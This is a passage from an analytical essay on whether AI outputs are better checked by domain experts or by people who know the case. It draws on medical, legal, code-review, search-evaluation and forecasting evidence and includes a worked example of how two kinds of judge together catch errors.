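| Medical assessment | 38% | 31% | 33% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 27% | 24% | 5% | 82% |

The AI drafts usually explained what might be wrong and what to do about it, which clinicians did much less often. The paid clinicians also asked more questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

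The physician had the domain expertise to know what to ask, but only the patient could say whether she was pregnant. This example therefore doesn't favor knowing the patient over domain expertise.

The clinicians who dealt with real patients asked the fewest questions, perhaps because they already knew the answers, as supporters of judges who know the case would expect. But they were also busy, while the paid clinicians had plenty of time and a form with a separate box for each kind of question. The study cannot separate these explanations.

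One result counts against relying on any single outside expert. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another's, scored 0.24, slightly below Gemini. A second clinician's reply is therefore a poor guide to what the first would send. But some of the disagreement is about style or habit. For example, some clinicians thought that telling patients what to do if they got worse was more of a burden than a benefit. The study did not follow up patients, so nobody knows whose replies were better for them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) also notes the lack of data on patient outcomes and on the time clinicians spent.

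### Errors that knowing the case does not reveal

The main objection to relying on people who know the case is that the daughter would not notice an overdose. She could know everything about her parent's finances and habits and still put the pills in the box. Doctors who know their patients can also get the context wrong, but they would at least recognise that the dose was too high.

The best reply is that domain errors repeat and contextual errors mostly do not. Pharmacologists can set a dose limit once, and pharmacy software can apply it to every prescription. Nobody can write a rule in advance for this patient's budget, so it makes sense to catch domain errors with general checks and leave the final decision to someone who knows the case. This fits Hayek's view that the man on the spot should decide, but with outside knowledge given to him in condensed form. The daughter, for example,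 needs to know that the dose is over the limit, but not why the limit exists.

Better models might strengthen this reply. If they make fewer domain errors, a larger share of their remaining errors will be contextual, unless they also get better at finding out about the case. The newest models' high scores on HealthBench are consistent with fewer domain errors, but they do not show what share of the remaining errors is contextual.

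The reply works less well for errors that break no simple limit, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and for errors that take both kinds of knowledge to catch. For example, a dose that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. The daughter may know about the kidneys without realising that they affect the dose, while a specialist would realise this but may have a record that does not mention them.

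## The case for splitting the judgment between them

The specialist and the patient's daughter would each catch an error that the other would miss. People who favour splitting the judgment would therefore ask each to assess the faults they can see. How much this helps depends on how common each kind of error is and how often each judge catches it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a domain error and another 100 contain a contextual error. An expert catches 80 of the domain errors and 20 of the contextual ones. A context holder catches 30 of the domain errors and 70 of the contextual ones. Each catches 100 of the 200 errors, so someone who compared only their totals would think it didn't matter who did the checking.

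Now suppose both check every output and either can reject it, so an error gets through only if both miss it. Suppose also that their misses are independent, so the context holder is no more likely to miss an error because the expert missed it. The expert misses 20% of domain errors and the context holder misses 70%, so both miss 14%, and together they catch 86 of the 100. The expert misses 80% of contextual errors and the context holder misses 30%, so both miss 24%, and they catch 76 of the 100. Together they catch 162 of the 200 errors.

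Some of this gain comes from having two people look. But if we again assume that their misses are independent, two experts would catch only 132 errors between them, and two context holders 142.

| Who checks | Domain errors caught | Contextual errors caught | Total | Total if domain errors halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| One context holder | 30 | 70 | 100 | 85 |
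| Two experts | 96 | 36 | 132 | 84 |
| Two context holders | 51 | 91 | 142 | 117 |
| One of each | 86 | 76 | 162 | 119 |

The last column assumes a better model that makes half as many domain errors. If each judge's catch rates stay the same, the context holder now catches 85 errors and the expert 60, and a second context holder is almost as useful as an expert. The catch rates may change, though, because the remaining domain errors could be subtler, and both judges would then miss more of them.

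Independence is also a generous assumption, because some errors are hard for everyone, but the mixed pair's result doesn't depend on it much. In the original example, suppose that neither the expert nor the context holder catches any errors outside their own specialty that the other misses. Together they still find 80 domain errors and 70 contextual ones, or 150. Two experts could find at most 140, and only if they never missed the same domain error or caught the same contextual one. Experts in a field have usually had similar training, so they probably miss many of the same errors.

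### When one judge has to do

If there is only enough time or money for one judge, the same reasoning shows which to choose. Let *d* be the share of outputs with a domain error and *c* the share with a contextual error. The expert catches a fraction *p* of the domain errors and *q* of the contextual ones, and the context holder catches *r* and *s*. The expert catches more errors overall when

*dp* + *cq* > *dr* + *cs*

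which rearranges to

*d*(*p* − *r*) > *c*(*s* − *q*)

The expert is the better single judge when the domain error rate times the expert's advantage on domain errors exceeds the contextual error rate times the context holder's advantage on contextual errors. In the example, each judge has an advantage of 50 percentage points, so the expert is the better judge whenever domain errors are more common than contextual ones.

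Helping one of the judges moves this break-even point. Suppose a good summary of the case lets the expert catch 50% of contextual errors instead of 20%. The expert would then catch 90 errors and the context holder 85, even with the domain errors halved. If software instead lets the context holder catch 60% of domain errors, up from 30%, the expert catches more errors only when domain errors are more than 2.5 times as common as contextual ones.

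Some errors do more harm than others, so each side of the condition should be weighted by harm. If the average domain error does three times as much harm as the average contextual one, the expert is again the better judge even after the domain errors halve, because 50 × 3 × 0.5 is 75 and 100 × 0.5 is 50. The weights will differ between uses, and domain errors probably deserve more weight in training than in approving a single prescription.

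Judges also reject good work, so a judge's net benefit is the harm they prevent minus both the harm of their false alarms and the cost of their time. If the expert and the context holder each wrongly reject 5% of the 800 good outputs, each rejects 40. If either can reject an output and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 78. The pair catches 62 more errors than one judge but rejects 38 more good outputs.

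That may be a good trade, but it gets worse as the model improves. When the model makes half as many domain errors, adding an expert to the context holder catches 34 more errors and rejects about 40 more good outputs. Each extra error caught then takes about 29 extra reviews, up from 16. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a needless rejection, which could be five minutes of rewriting or a week's delay in a patient's treatment.

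### Google's approvals for code

Google requires three approvals for changes to its shared code, according to its chapter on code review. Another engineer, often a teammate, checks that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone certified in the programming language, a status Google calls "readability", checks that the code follows the language's style and best practices.

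The owner is a context holder, who asks, for example, whether the team has the skills to maintain the new code. The certified engineer can come from anywhere in the company and contributes narrow domain expertise. When different people give the approvals, the author usually gets the peer's agreement before going to the owner. The owner can then focus on whether the change suits the codebase, without studying every line.

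In most reviews, however, one person gives all three approvals. Authors who qualify can also cover the owner's approval and the language approval. A technical lead who owns the code and has the language certification needs only one colleague to agree, while an intern making the same change needs approval from an owner and a certified engineer, who may be the same person. So Google requires both kinds of knowledge for every change, but not two separate judges.

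Google separates the roles because, at its scale, it would be hard to send every change to someone with all the qualifications. It has also found that the first approval matters most and that additional reviewers soon add too little to justify the effort. When several people review a change, Google wants them to look at different aspects of it. This fits the worked example, where adding a second expert to the first catches 32 more errors and adding a context holder instead catches 62 more. However, Google gives no error counts, so its experience shows that a large company can run a split system but not that the system catches more errors.

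Google's rules for automatically generated changes are closer to the problem of checking AI outputs, although they cover tools that make large-scale edits across the codebase, not language models. Designated reviewers who can approve changes anywhere in the codebase handle the low-risk ones. Google may ask engineers who work on the affected code to review a change if it is risky or needs local knowledge. These engineers should raise only problems specific to their own code and take complaints about the tool to an oversight group. One engineer may be making hundreds of these changes at once, so irrelevant comments on even a small share of them would slow the work down.

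This division of work makes sense when the same tool produces all the outputs. If the tool has a general fault, the oversight group can fix it once, so hundreds of local reviewers don't each have to argue about it. The division works less well if the tool's faults vary unpredictably from one output to the next, as a language model's often do.

### Whose doctor to believe

US disability programs have faced a similar choice for decades. A claimant's own doctor may say the claimant cannot work, while a doctor who has only read the file or done one examination says the opposite. Both have medical training, but the treating doctor usually knows more about the case.

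US appeals courts developed a rule favouring the opinions of doctors who treat the claimant, and the government adopted it for Social Security disability claims in 1991. The Social Security Administration's *Evaluating opinion evidence for claims filed before March 27, 2017* sets out a version of this rule. The agency generally gives these doctors' opinions more weight because they can probably provide a "detailed, longitudinal picture" of the patient's condition and may offer a perspective that test results and one-off examinations cannot.

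A treating doctor's opinion on the nature and severity of a condition gets controlling weight, meaning that it settles the point, if it is well supported by accepted clinical and laboratory methods and not inconsistent with the other substantial evidence. Otherwise, officials weigh it using factors that include the length of the relationship and whether the doctor is a specialist in the relevant field. An opinion carries less weight if the doctor knows the patient but not the problem. For example, if an ophthalmologist has heard about a patient's neck pain during eye examinations, their opinion on it gets less weight than that of a doctor who has treated it.

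The agency dropped the rule for claims filed from 27 March 2017. The Social Security Administration's *Revisions to Rules Regarding the Evaluation of Medical Evidence* (2017) explains the change and replies to public comments. Supporters of the old rule argued that a treating doctor's evidence had special value because of the doctor's relationship with the patient. They also liked its ranking, which put treating doctors first, doctors who had examined the patient once second, and doctors who had only read the file last. One commenter warned that officials would find evidence harder to evaluate without the ranking.

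The agency replied that many patients now see several clinicians and are less likely to have a lasting relationship with one doctor. It also complained that courts were focusing on whether officials had explained the weight they gave to treating doctors rather than on whether the evidence supported the decision. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, blamed much of the litigation on the difficulty of deciding who counted as a treating doctor. It added that the rule sometimes put that doctor's opinion above conflicting evidence from better-qualified professionals who also knew the claimant's condition.

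Most of these are practical objections to ranking doctors by relationship, and they do not show that doctors who know their patients judge disability less accurately. The agency did report that nearly 98% of its initial decisions in 2015 were accurate, but it cited this as a sign that officials followed its policies, which then included the old rule. The objections still matter for anyone who wants people who know the case to check AI outputs. A requirement that "the patient's own doctor" approve a recommendation is of little use to someone who sees a different clinician at every visit.

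The Social Security Administration's current rule, *How we consider and articulate medical opinions and prior administrative medical findings*, gives no doctor's opinion automatic priority. The two most important factors are how well the doctor supports the opinion with evidence and explanation, and how consistent it is with the other evidence. The doctor's relationship with the patient and specialism still count, and officials must discuss these and similar factors when two differing opinions are equally well supported and equally consistent. An appeals court ruling, summarised by the Oregon State Bar, confirms that the old ranking of opinions has gone but the relationship is still relevant.

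This approach judges the reasons more than the person who gives them, which helps an outside expert who explains a conclusion well. It may be unfair to people who know the case, because their knowledge is often hard to document. A family doctor who has watched a patient struggle for ten years may be right about what the patient can do but have few test results to support it.

In *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court had already refused to extend the old rule to disability plans run by private employers. Kenneth Nord had a desk job and suffered from hip and back pain. His doctors said degenerative disc disease and chronic pain left him unable to work. A neurologist who examined him for the company agreed about the disease and the pain but thought he could do desk work if he took pain medication. The plan refused to pay. An appeals court found for Nord because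 the plan had not properly justified rejecting his doctors' opinions, and the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside.

The Court's main reason was that neither the statute on employer plans nor the regulations under it required plans to favour treating doctors. But it also considered accuracy. It accepted that treating doctors may have had more opportunity to know the patient, and that doctors whom plans hire repeatedly may have an incentive to find people fit for work. It also noted that a treating doctor may have known the patient only briefly, may lack a specialist's expertise, and may lean towards "disabled" in a close case. The Court said that research might help settle whether deferring to treating doctors makes decisions more accurate, but that courts were poorly equipped to do that research.

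The ruling did not make the company's doctor the better judge. Plans still may not arbitrarily ignore reliable evidence from a claimant's doctor. According to the law review article *Weighing Medical Judgments*, some courts have also treated Nord's case as different from the ones before them and continued to give treating doctors more weight than reviewing doctors.

The judgment in Nord's case is also hard to split neatly. The doctors agreed on the diagnosis, which was the purely medical part, but disagreed about whether he could do his job. That depended on the usual effects of the disease and the medication, how much pain he was in, and what the job required. It is hard to say whether an expert or a context holder should have made the final judgment.

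### What AI rules require of reviewers

The EU's AI Act leans towards expertise. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. The article does not require these people to know the case, so a bank could presumably comply with a well-trained reviewer who has never spoken to the loan applicant. Organisations must often tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but the article does not require them to ask those people whether the output fits their circumstances.

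The European Commission's *Article 14* requires overseers to be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. All of this is knowledge of the AI system, which a person can have without knowing much about medicine or the patient.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two reviewers to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Both reviewers need the same qualifications, so the pair is closer to two experts than to one expert and one person who knows the case. Two experts are the weakest pair in the worked example, but checking a face match probably involves little context.

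Organisations do not have to follow these oversight rules yet. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late.

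California's SB 1120 covers both kinds of knowledge, though only for health insurance. Since January 2025, the law has limited how insurers can use AI when they decide whether to cover a treatment. Insurers in the state denied about a quarter of claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that an AI tool must take account of the patient's medical history, the individual clinical circumstances that the patient's provider presents, and other relevant information in the record. It must not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The tool may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed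 health professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues can decide what is medically necessary.

The requirement for a competent clinician partly predates SB 1120. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) notes that earlier law described such reviewers as the people who approve or deny requests. The bill mainly adds a limit on what AI may do and a duty to use the patient's own information.

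SB 1120 brings both kinds of knowledge into the decision without requiring a reviewer who has both. The patient's doctor supplies the context in writing, and a clinician who may never have met the patient decides. This works if the important facts are clinical and someone has written them down. In the blood pressure example they are neither clinical nor written down, so a reviewer could follow the law carefully and still approve the higher dose.

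### Cost, responsibility and disagreement

The most obvious objection to splitting the judgment is that two reviews take roughly twice as much time as one, and context holders, such as family doctors, often have little time to spare. Google's answer is to look for one person who has both kinds of knowledge and bring in others only when that fails. Another answer is to use the second judge only where the first has an important blind spot. A specialist could approve a standard vaccine without consulting the family doctor, but should probably consult them before changing a drug that the patient has to pay for. But someone has to recognise which cases need a second opinion, and the specialist in the blood pressure example saw no sign of a problem.

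Splitting the judgment can also dilute responsibility. If the family doctor assumes the specialist has checked the dose, and the specialist assumes the family doctor would have noticed anything odd about the patient, both may check less carefully. Google's code owners are meant to rely on the first reviewer in this way. In the worked example, though, each judge would have to catch about 44% fewer errors than they would alone for the pair to do no better than a single careful judge. Requiring reviewers to work separately, as the EU does for biometric identification, may reduce the problem. Telling each reviewer exactly which questions are theirs also helps.

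Deciding what to do when the two disagree is harder. In the example, rejecting an output when either judge objects catches 162 errors but raises 78 false alarms. Rejecting only when both object cuts the false alarms to two but catches only 38 errors, far fewer than either judge catches alone, because most errors are visible mainly to one of them. A majority or consensus rule therefore loses most of the benefit of splitting the judgment, even though it may seem like the fair way to combine two opinions.

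The argument best supports giving each judge the final say on their own questions. The expert can reject an unsafe dose even if the patient's family is happy with it, and the family doctor can reject a drug the patient won't take even if the dose fits the guideline. If each judge sticks to their own kind of error, they catch 150 errors. They would probably raise fewer false alarms too, since neither would be guessing about things they know little about. But someone still has to decide which judge a question belongs to, and Nord's doctors show that this can be what the dispute is about.

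Social Security gives the final decision to a third person. Even under the old rule, a treating doctor's statement that a patient was "disabled" had no special weight, because doctors gave evidence about the condition and an agency official decided whether the patient was disabled. This makes one person clearly responsible, but that person may know neither medicine nor the patient, and would then have to judge the doctors by how well they argue.

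Some errors escape both judges unless they talk to each other. For example, a specialist who doesn't know that a patient's kidneys are failing might approve a standard dose that is dangerous for that patient, and the patient's daughter might not realize that the kidneys matter. To catch the error, the specialist would have to ask about the kidneys, or the daughter would have to mention them, before either gave an opinion. Talking takes longer than approving separately, and it makes the judgments less independent, since a daughter who has just heard a specialist call the dose standard may be reluctant to object.

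## What happened when both kinds of judge rated the same work

The worked example used invented catch rates. To find real ones, researchers would have to give experts and context holders the same outputs to judge, which they have rarely done with AI systems. They have done it more often with search engines, where judges rate how well a web page or a list of results answers a search, and the context holder is the person who made the search.

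### Cohen's kappa

Many of these studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance. Suppose two judges sort the same 100 web pages into relevant and irrelevant, and each calls 30 of them relevant. They agree on 80 pages, 20 relevant and 60 irrelevant. If they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on 58 pages on average, 9 relevant (0.3 × 0.3) and 49 irrelevant (0.7 × 0.7). They agreed on 22 more pages than that, out of a possible 42 more, so their kappa is 22/42, or 0.52.

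Kappa can be low even when judges agree on most pages, if one label is rare. If two judges each call four of 100 pages relevant and only one page is on both lists, they agree on 94 pages. But they would agree on about 92 by chance, so their kappa is only 0.22.

### Judges with and without expertise

Bailey and colleagues asked whether their gold, silver and bronze judges were interchangeable. The gold judges were task experts who had set the search topics, the silver judges were task experts who had not, and the bronze judges were non-experts who had not set the topics. Agreement between the three groups was low. But the gold judges agreed more with the silver judges than with the bronze ones, according to *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013). If the person who set the topic is unavailable, an expert is apparently a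 better substitute than a non-expert.

The disagreements had a small but consistent effect on which search systems came out best. Bailey and colleagues published two versions of their abstract with nearly opposite conclusions. In the version on Microsoft's website, they write that bronze judges "may not be able to substitute" for the others. In the version on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, they conclude that bronze judges may be able to, "with some caution". They prefer gold judges in both versions.

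Comparing gold with silver judges shows what an expert gains from knowing the case. But every judge who had set a topic was also an expert, so the study cannot show whether a layperson who knows the case would do better than an expert who doesn't. Most people who ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar are laypeople who know the case.

Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008) looked at expertise alone, comparing experts with general raters on searches about programming and biomedicine. Chouldechova and Mease report that the experts gave better and more thorough judgments, while the general raters paid too much attention to how prominently the search words appeared on the page. For example, a page that keeps repeating an error message may look like a good answer to someone who can't tell whether the suggested fix would work.

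The general raters' judgments improved when experts wrote down what the searcher probably wanted. These experts had not made the searches either, so part of their expertise was knowing what people who make such searches usually need. An expert can guess some of the context, and will guess well when the case is typical.

### People judging their own searches

Chouldechova and Mease tested accuracy as well as agreement. Over 19 weeks, paid raters in the United States submitted 23,530 Google searches they had made for their own purposes. The researchers then sent each search they drew from this collection to the rater who had made it and to five others. The raters saw two lists of ten results side by side and chose the one they would prefer if they had made the search. The screen did not show which searches were their own.

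To know which list was better, the researchers assumed that Google's ranking is better on average than any rearrangement of it. In five experiments, they made the worse list by changing this order or by dropping a word from the search. For example, someone who had searched for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" would see the results next to those for "Chase Freedom double warranty". The table shows how many judges a researcher would need to identify the better list at the usual 5% significance level.

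| Experiment | What made the worse list worse | Owners needed | Other raters needed | Significant owner advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results 42–50 in place of results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| 2 | Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 | Yes |
| 3 | Results 11 and 12 moved up to places 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 | No |
| 4 | Result 21 inserted at place 5, above results 15–19 | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
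| 5 | Third word of the search dropped | 24 | 43 | Yes |

The owners' advantage on a single judgment was small. The researchers gave 1 point for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse one. Owners' averages were 0.003 to 0.049 points higher. But the averages were only 0.03 to 0.37, and the number of judges needed falls with the square of the average. In experiment 2, the owners' preference was about 30% stronger relative to the spread of their answers, which cut the number of judges needed by 41%.

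In experiment 1, owners chose the worse list about as often as other raters but more often had a preference. In experiment 5, owners chose the worse list less often than other raters did. Perhaps they knew better than other raters which words in their search mattered.

Another explanation is that owners recognised results they had seen before. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better list was Google's actual top ten, and two of these experiments showed the largest savings. The researchers designed experiment 1 to avoid this problem by replacing everything after the first result in both lists. Owners still had a significant advantage there, though the saving was only 21%. In experiment 3, where memory could have helped, owners had almost no advantage. So memory might explain some of the results but probably not all.

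A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering, and nobody knew which list was better. Other raters disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral, and the difference was significant. Data from live traffic were also closer to neutral, which suggests the owners were more like real users. Google did not publish the details, so outsiders can't check this.

It is also unclear why owners did better. Owners know what they were looking for, which is case context. Chouldechova and Mease point out that owners also probably know more about the subject than a random rater. They may also read more carefully because the subject interests them. Separating these explanations would take another group of raters, such as people who share the owner's hobby but did not make the search.

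The lists in these experiments were the same for everyone. Chouldechova and Mease expected owners' advantage to grow as search engines tailored results to each user, perhaps until other people's judgments became useless for many purposes. The same could happen with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, because a stranger reading one answer won't know what the user told it last month.

### When the person who set the topic is wrong

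People who know the case also make mistakes. For *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote 50 search topics themselves, such as whether lilies are poisonous to cats, and graded about 200 web pages per topic as highly relevant, relevant or irrelevant. Two outsiders, one from a group of five students and one from a group of five professional labellers, graded the same pages. The outsiders also saw a sentence in which the topic setter said what they wanted to know.

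The outsiders were more generous than the topic setters, who called 31% of the pages at least relevant, against 36% for the professionals and 46% for the students. To find out why, the researchers had the topic setters reread 218 pages that they had called irrelevant but that both outsiders had called relevant, with at least one choosing "highly relevant". The topic setters changed their minds about 102 of these pages, or 47%, and often noted that they did not know how they had missed them.

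Some of these pages were borderline. One topic setter, who wanted the price of a PlayStation 5, rejected 15 disputed pages at first but accepted 14 of them the second time. The setter said one page was mainly about something else but did mention the price.

The 47% figure applies only to the most doubtful verdicts. The setters had called 3,537 pages on those topics irrelevant, so they reversed about 3% of those verdicts. When they rechecked the pages, they also knew that both outsiders had called them relevant, which may have swayed them. They did not recheck pages that they had accepted and the outsiders had rejected, so the study cannot show how often they would have changed those verdicts.

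Still, someone who knows what they want can miss it on the 150th page. A developer who treats users' verdicts as correct will count some of these misses as errors by the AI or by other judges. Sending back to the user only the outputs on which they and two careful outsiders disagree would take fairly little work.

Sakai and colleagues also compared how the groups ranked 18 sets of search results, most of which came from competing systems. The table uses a form of kappa that gives extra weight to two-grade disagreements. The last column shows roughly how often two groups put a pair of systems in the same order on the two most stable quality measures, where chance would give 50%.

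| Groups compared | Kappa on single pages | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Topic setters and professionals | 0.53 | 87–90% |
| Topic setters and students | 0.44 | 72–75% |
| Students and professionals | 0.46 | 74–76% |

The differences in kappa were not statistically significant, and the students agreed with the topic setters about as well as with the professionals. So knowing what the search was for did not make the topic setters' ratings very different, perhaps because they had written it down for the other judges. Whether the outsiders were professionals or students seems to have mattered more. The professionals spent about 41 seconds on each page, the topic setters 26 and the students 21. Sakai and colleagues suspect that the professionals were more motivated because they had continuing jobs and a reputation to protect.

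### Disagreeing on pages but agreeing on systems

Search researchers have long known that judges can disagree about many pages and still rank search systems in much the same order. Ellen Voorhees reported this for news searches in 2000. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it still holds. Eight search researchers regraded many of the pages from a widely used 2019 set of 43 searches, with two researchers for each search.

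The new judges and the original ones agreed little better than chance. Kappa was between 0.11 and 0.19 on a four-grade scale, and only about 0.3 after the researchers reduced the grades to relevant and irrelevant. Yet the old and new grades put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. In Sakai and colleagues' study, the topic setters and students agreed more than these judges did on single pages, but less on the order of systems. The two kinds of kappa are not strictly comparable, but agreement on single items is a poor guide to agreement on rankings.

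Missing context seems to have caused some of the disagreement. One search was for types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, in people with cerebral palsy. One judge imagined that the searcher had a sibling with cerebral palsy and wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected almost every page, imagining a medical reader who already knew the terms and needed only the link between the two conditions. The searches came from Microsoft's Bing logs, so nobody could ask the real searcher what they wanted. The original judges had not made the searches either, so the study shows that strangers rank systems much as other strangers do, but not whether the searchers would rank them the same way.

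Rankings stay the same despite such disagreement because a system's score is an average over many items, and random mistakes largely cancel out. Suppose one chatbot gives good answers 70% of the time and another 60%. A judge who gets a random quarter of verdicts wrong will approve 60% of the first chatbot's answers and 55% of the second's. This judge's kappa with the correct verdicts is a little under 0.5, but over enough answers the better chatbot will still score higher.

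Mistakes that favour one system do not cancel out, even over many answers. Suppose another judge is always right about the first chatbot but approves half of the second one's bad answers because they are fluent. This judge approves 70% of the first chatbot's answers and 80% of the second's, and so prefers the worse chatbot despite being right about 90% of all answers, compared with 75% for the careless judge.

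An outside expert who misses contextual errors will probably still rank two models correctly if both make such errors equally often. But if only one model asks users about their circumstances, the expert may not see its advantage and might even mark it down for asking questions that seem unnecessary.

Rankings are also more likely to change with the judges when systems score close together or have adapted to particular judges. Parry and colleagues found that systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank the most under the new grades. One system, which used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a plain keyword search, fell significantly. The researchers worry that after years of improving systems against the same judgments, developers may have fitted them to one set of opinions. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect, the best systems scored between 0.78 and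 0.80 against the original grades. The new human judges, treated as search systems, scored at most 0.81. A system that scored much higher might only be better at predicting the original judges' tastes.

These results don't help with approving single outputs. A specialist whose average ratings rank AI systems perfectly could still approve the wrong dose for a particular patient.

### Emotions in posts and conversations with chatbots

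In fields other than search, researchers have compared people's judgments of their own words and conversations with strangers' judgments of them. The strangers were usually paid raters without special expertise, so they are more like bronze judges than outside experts.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 Americans to submit 729 of their own social media posts and mark each as neutral or with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three had the same age group, gender and race as the author, and three differed on at least two of these. For each emotion, the researchers compared the strangers' majority label with the author's. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

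The study also used a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the emotions the author marked and adds few others. Similar strangers averaged 0.32 and dissimilar ones 0.28, so belonging to the same group helped a little. The majority verdict of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.40. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

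Strangers identified the author's emotion well when the post named it, as when a happy author used the word "happy", but badly when it didn't. In one post that didn't, the author introduced a pet dove with a smiley face and labelled the post as love, excitement and optimism. Other posts came from discussions on Reddit, and the strangers could not see what the author was replying to.

The authors' labels may not always be right, though. Some authors marked a post as neutral although its language was plainly emotional. The researchers thought some labels might be careless, but they had no way to overrule an author. Whose labels to use as the reference also depends on the purpose. A chatbot that supports people in distress needs to identify what the author feels, while a moderator deciding whether a post will upset people may care more about how readers take it.

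*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) also compared users' ratings with strangers' ratings, using 1,920 conversations with four chatbots that predate ChatGPT. The users acted out an assigned emotional situation and then rated the chatbot. Strangers later read the conversations and rated them on the same scales. The correlation between users' and strangers' ratings was only 0.32 for single conversations, but 0.97 for the chatbots' average ratings.

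The second figure overstates how well the strangers did. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared only the order of the averages, the correlation was 0.61 and not statistically significant. With only four chatbots, one that stands out can produce a very high ordinary correlation even if judges disagree about the order of the rest. That may have happened here, since the strangers' ratings clearly separated only one chatbot from the others. The users' ratings also depended on whether the situation was happy or sad, and the strangers' ratings did not show this effect.

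GPT-4, given detailed instructions, matched the users' ratings more closely than the human strangers did, with a correlation of 0.58 on single conversations. But the strangers barely agreed with each other either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.11, and the researchers rejected a quarter of the submissions as poor work. Carelessness therefore probably explains some of the gap between users and strangers, and better raters would reduce it. On the other hand, the users were only playing a role. Someone who brought a real problem to the chatbot would have known much more that a stranger could not see.

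### Warehouse planners and students

The studies of emotions and chatbots measured accuracy against the first party's own answer, so nobody else could be more accurate. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can later be checked against the actual figure. It is also one of the few areas where researchers have compared people who have only domain expertise with people who have only knowledge of the case.

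*The need for contextual and technical knowledge in judgmental forecasting* (Sanders and Ritzman, 1992) compared forecasts by practitioners, students and statistical methods for each of 22 real series of business data. The practitioners knew the products but had no training in data analysis or forecasting methods. According to *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998), they were warehouse planners who predicted one day ahead. The students knew nothing about the products and had one of two levels of technical training.

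The practitioners' forecasts were better than the students' in almost every comparison, and technical knowledge helped little. Everyone's forecasts got worse as a series varied more relative to its average, but the practitioners' forecasts became more useful compared with the alternatives. If a warehouse ships about 100 boxes of a product every day, any sensible method will forecast well. If it ships 20 boxes on most days and 400 on a few, a formula will forecast poorly, but a planner may know that a large customer has just placed an order.

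Psychologists call a fact like the large order a broken-leg cue. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can do better. The patient who stopped taking the drug is a similar case. In their review *Judgmental Forecasting*, Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock note that most forecasting experiments use invented data series with no background. Forecasters in those experiments have no such facts to use, so the results may understate the value of context.

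This is probably the clearest evidence in favour of context holders, but the practitioners' knowledge included general experience of forecasting in their industry, which is partly domain expertise. Statistical training did little for the students, but the study does not show that a pharmacologist's knowledge would be as dispensable. The two groups also differed in age and experience, and no group had both kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and Collopy add that the conditions were ideal for human judgment, because the planners knew a lot and had to forecast only one day ahead.

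The practitioners were also making their own forecasts rather than checking someone else's. A planner who reviews an AI system's forecast might accept a plausible number without thinking about an order that arrived that morning.

Combining context-based forecasts with statistical ones often worked better than using either alone. Armstrong and Collopy calculated from figures in an earlier study by Sanders and Ritzman that combined forecasts were about 15.8% more accurate than the typical forecast that went into them. In *Bringing judgment into combination forecasts* (1995), Sanders and Ritzman found that forecasts based on context improved the combination more than forecasts based on technical knowledge. The right weight for context rose roughly in line with the series' variability. A warehouse could therefore rely mostly on a statistical model for its steady products and save its planners'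 time for the erratic ones.

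## Whether knowing the patient leads to better medical decisions

Medical decisions can rarely be checked as clearly as a warehouse planner's forecast, which turns out right or wrong the next day. But medicine has far more data on how people fare when the person deciding does or doesn't know them. Nearly all of it concerns decisions that doctors made themselves, not AI outputs that they checked.

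### Actors with hidden complications

In Weiner and colleagues' 2010 experiment on contextual errors, actors posing as patients made unannounced visits to 111 internists at 14 US practices between 2007 and 2009. Each actor followed one of four scenarios and gave two hints that something might be wrong, one medical and one about the patient's life.

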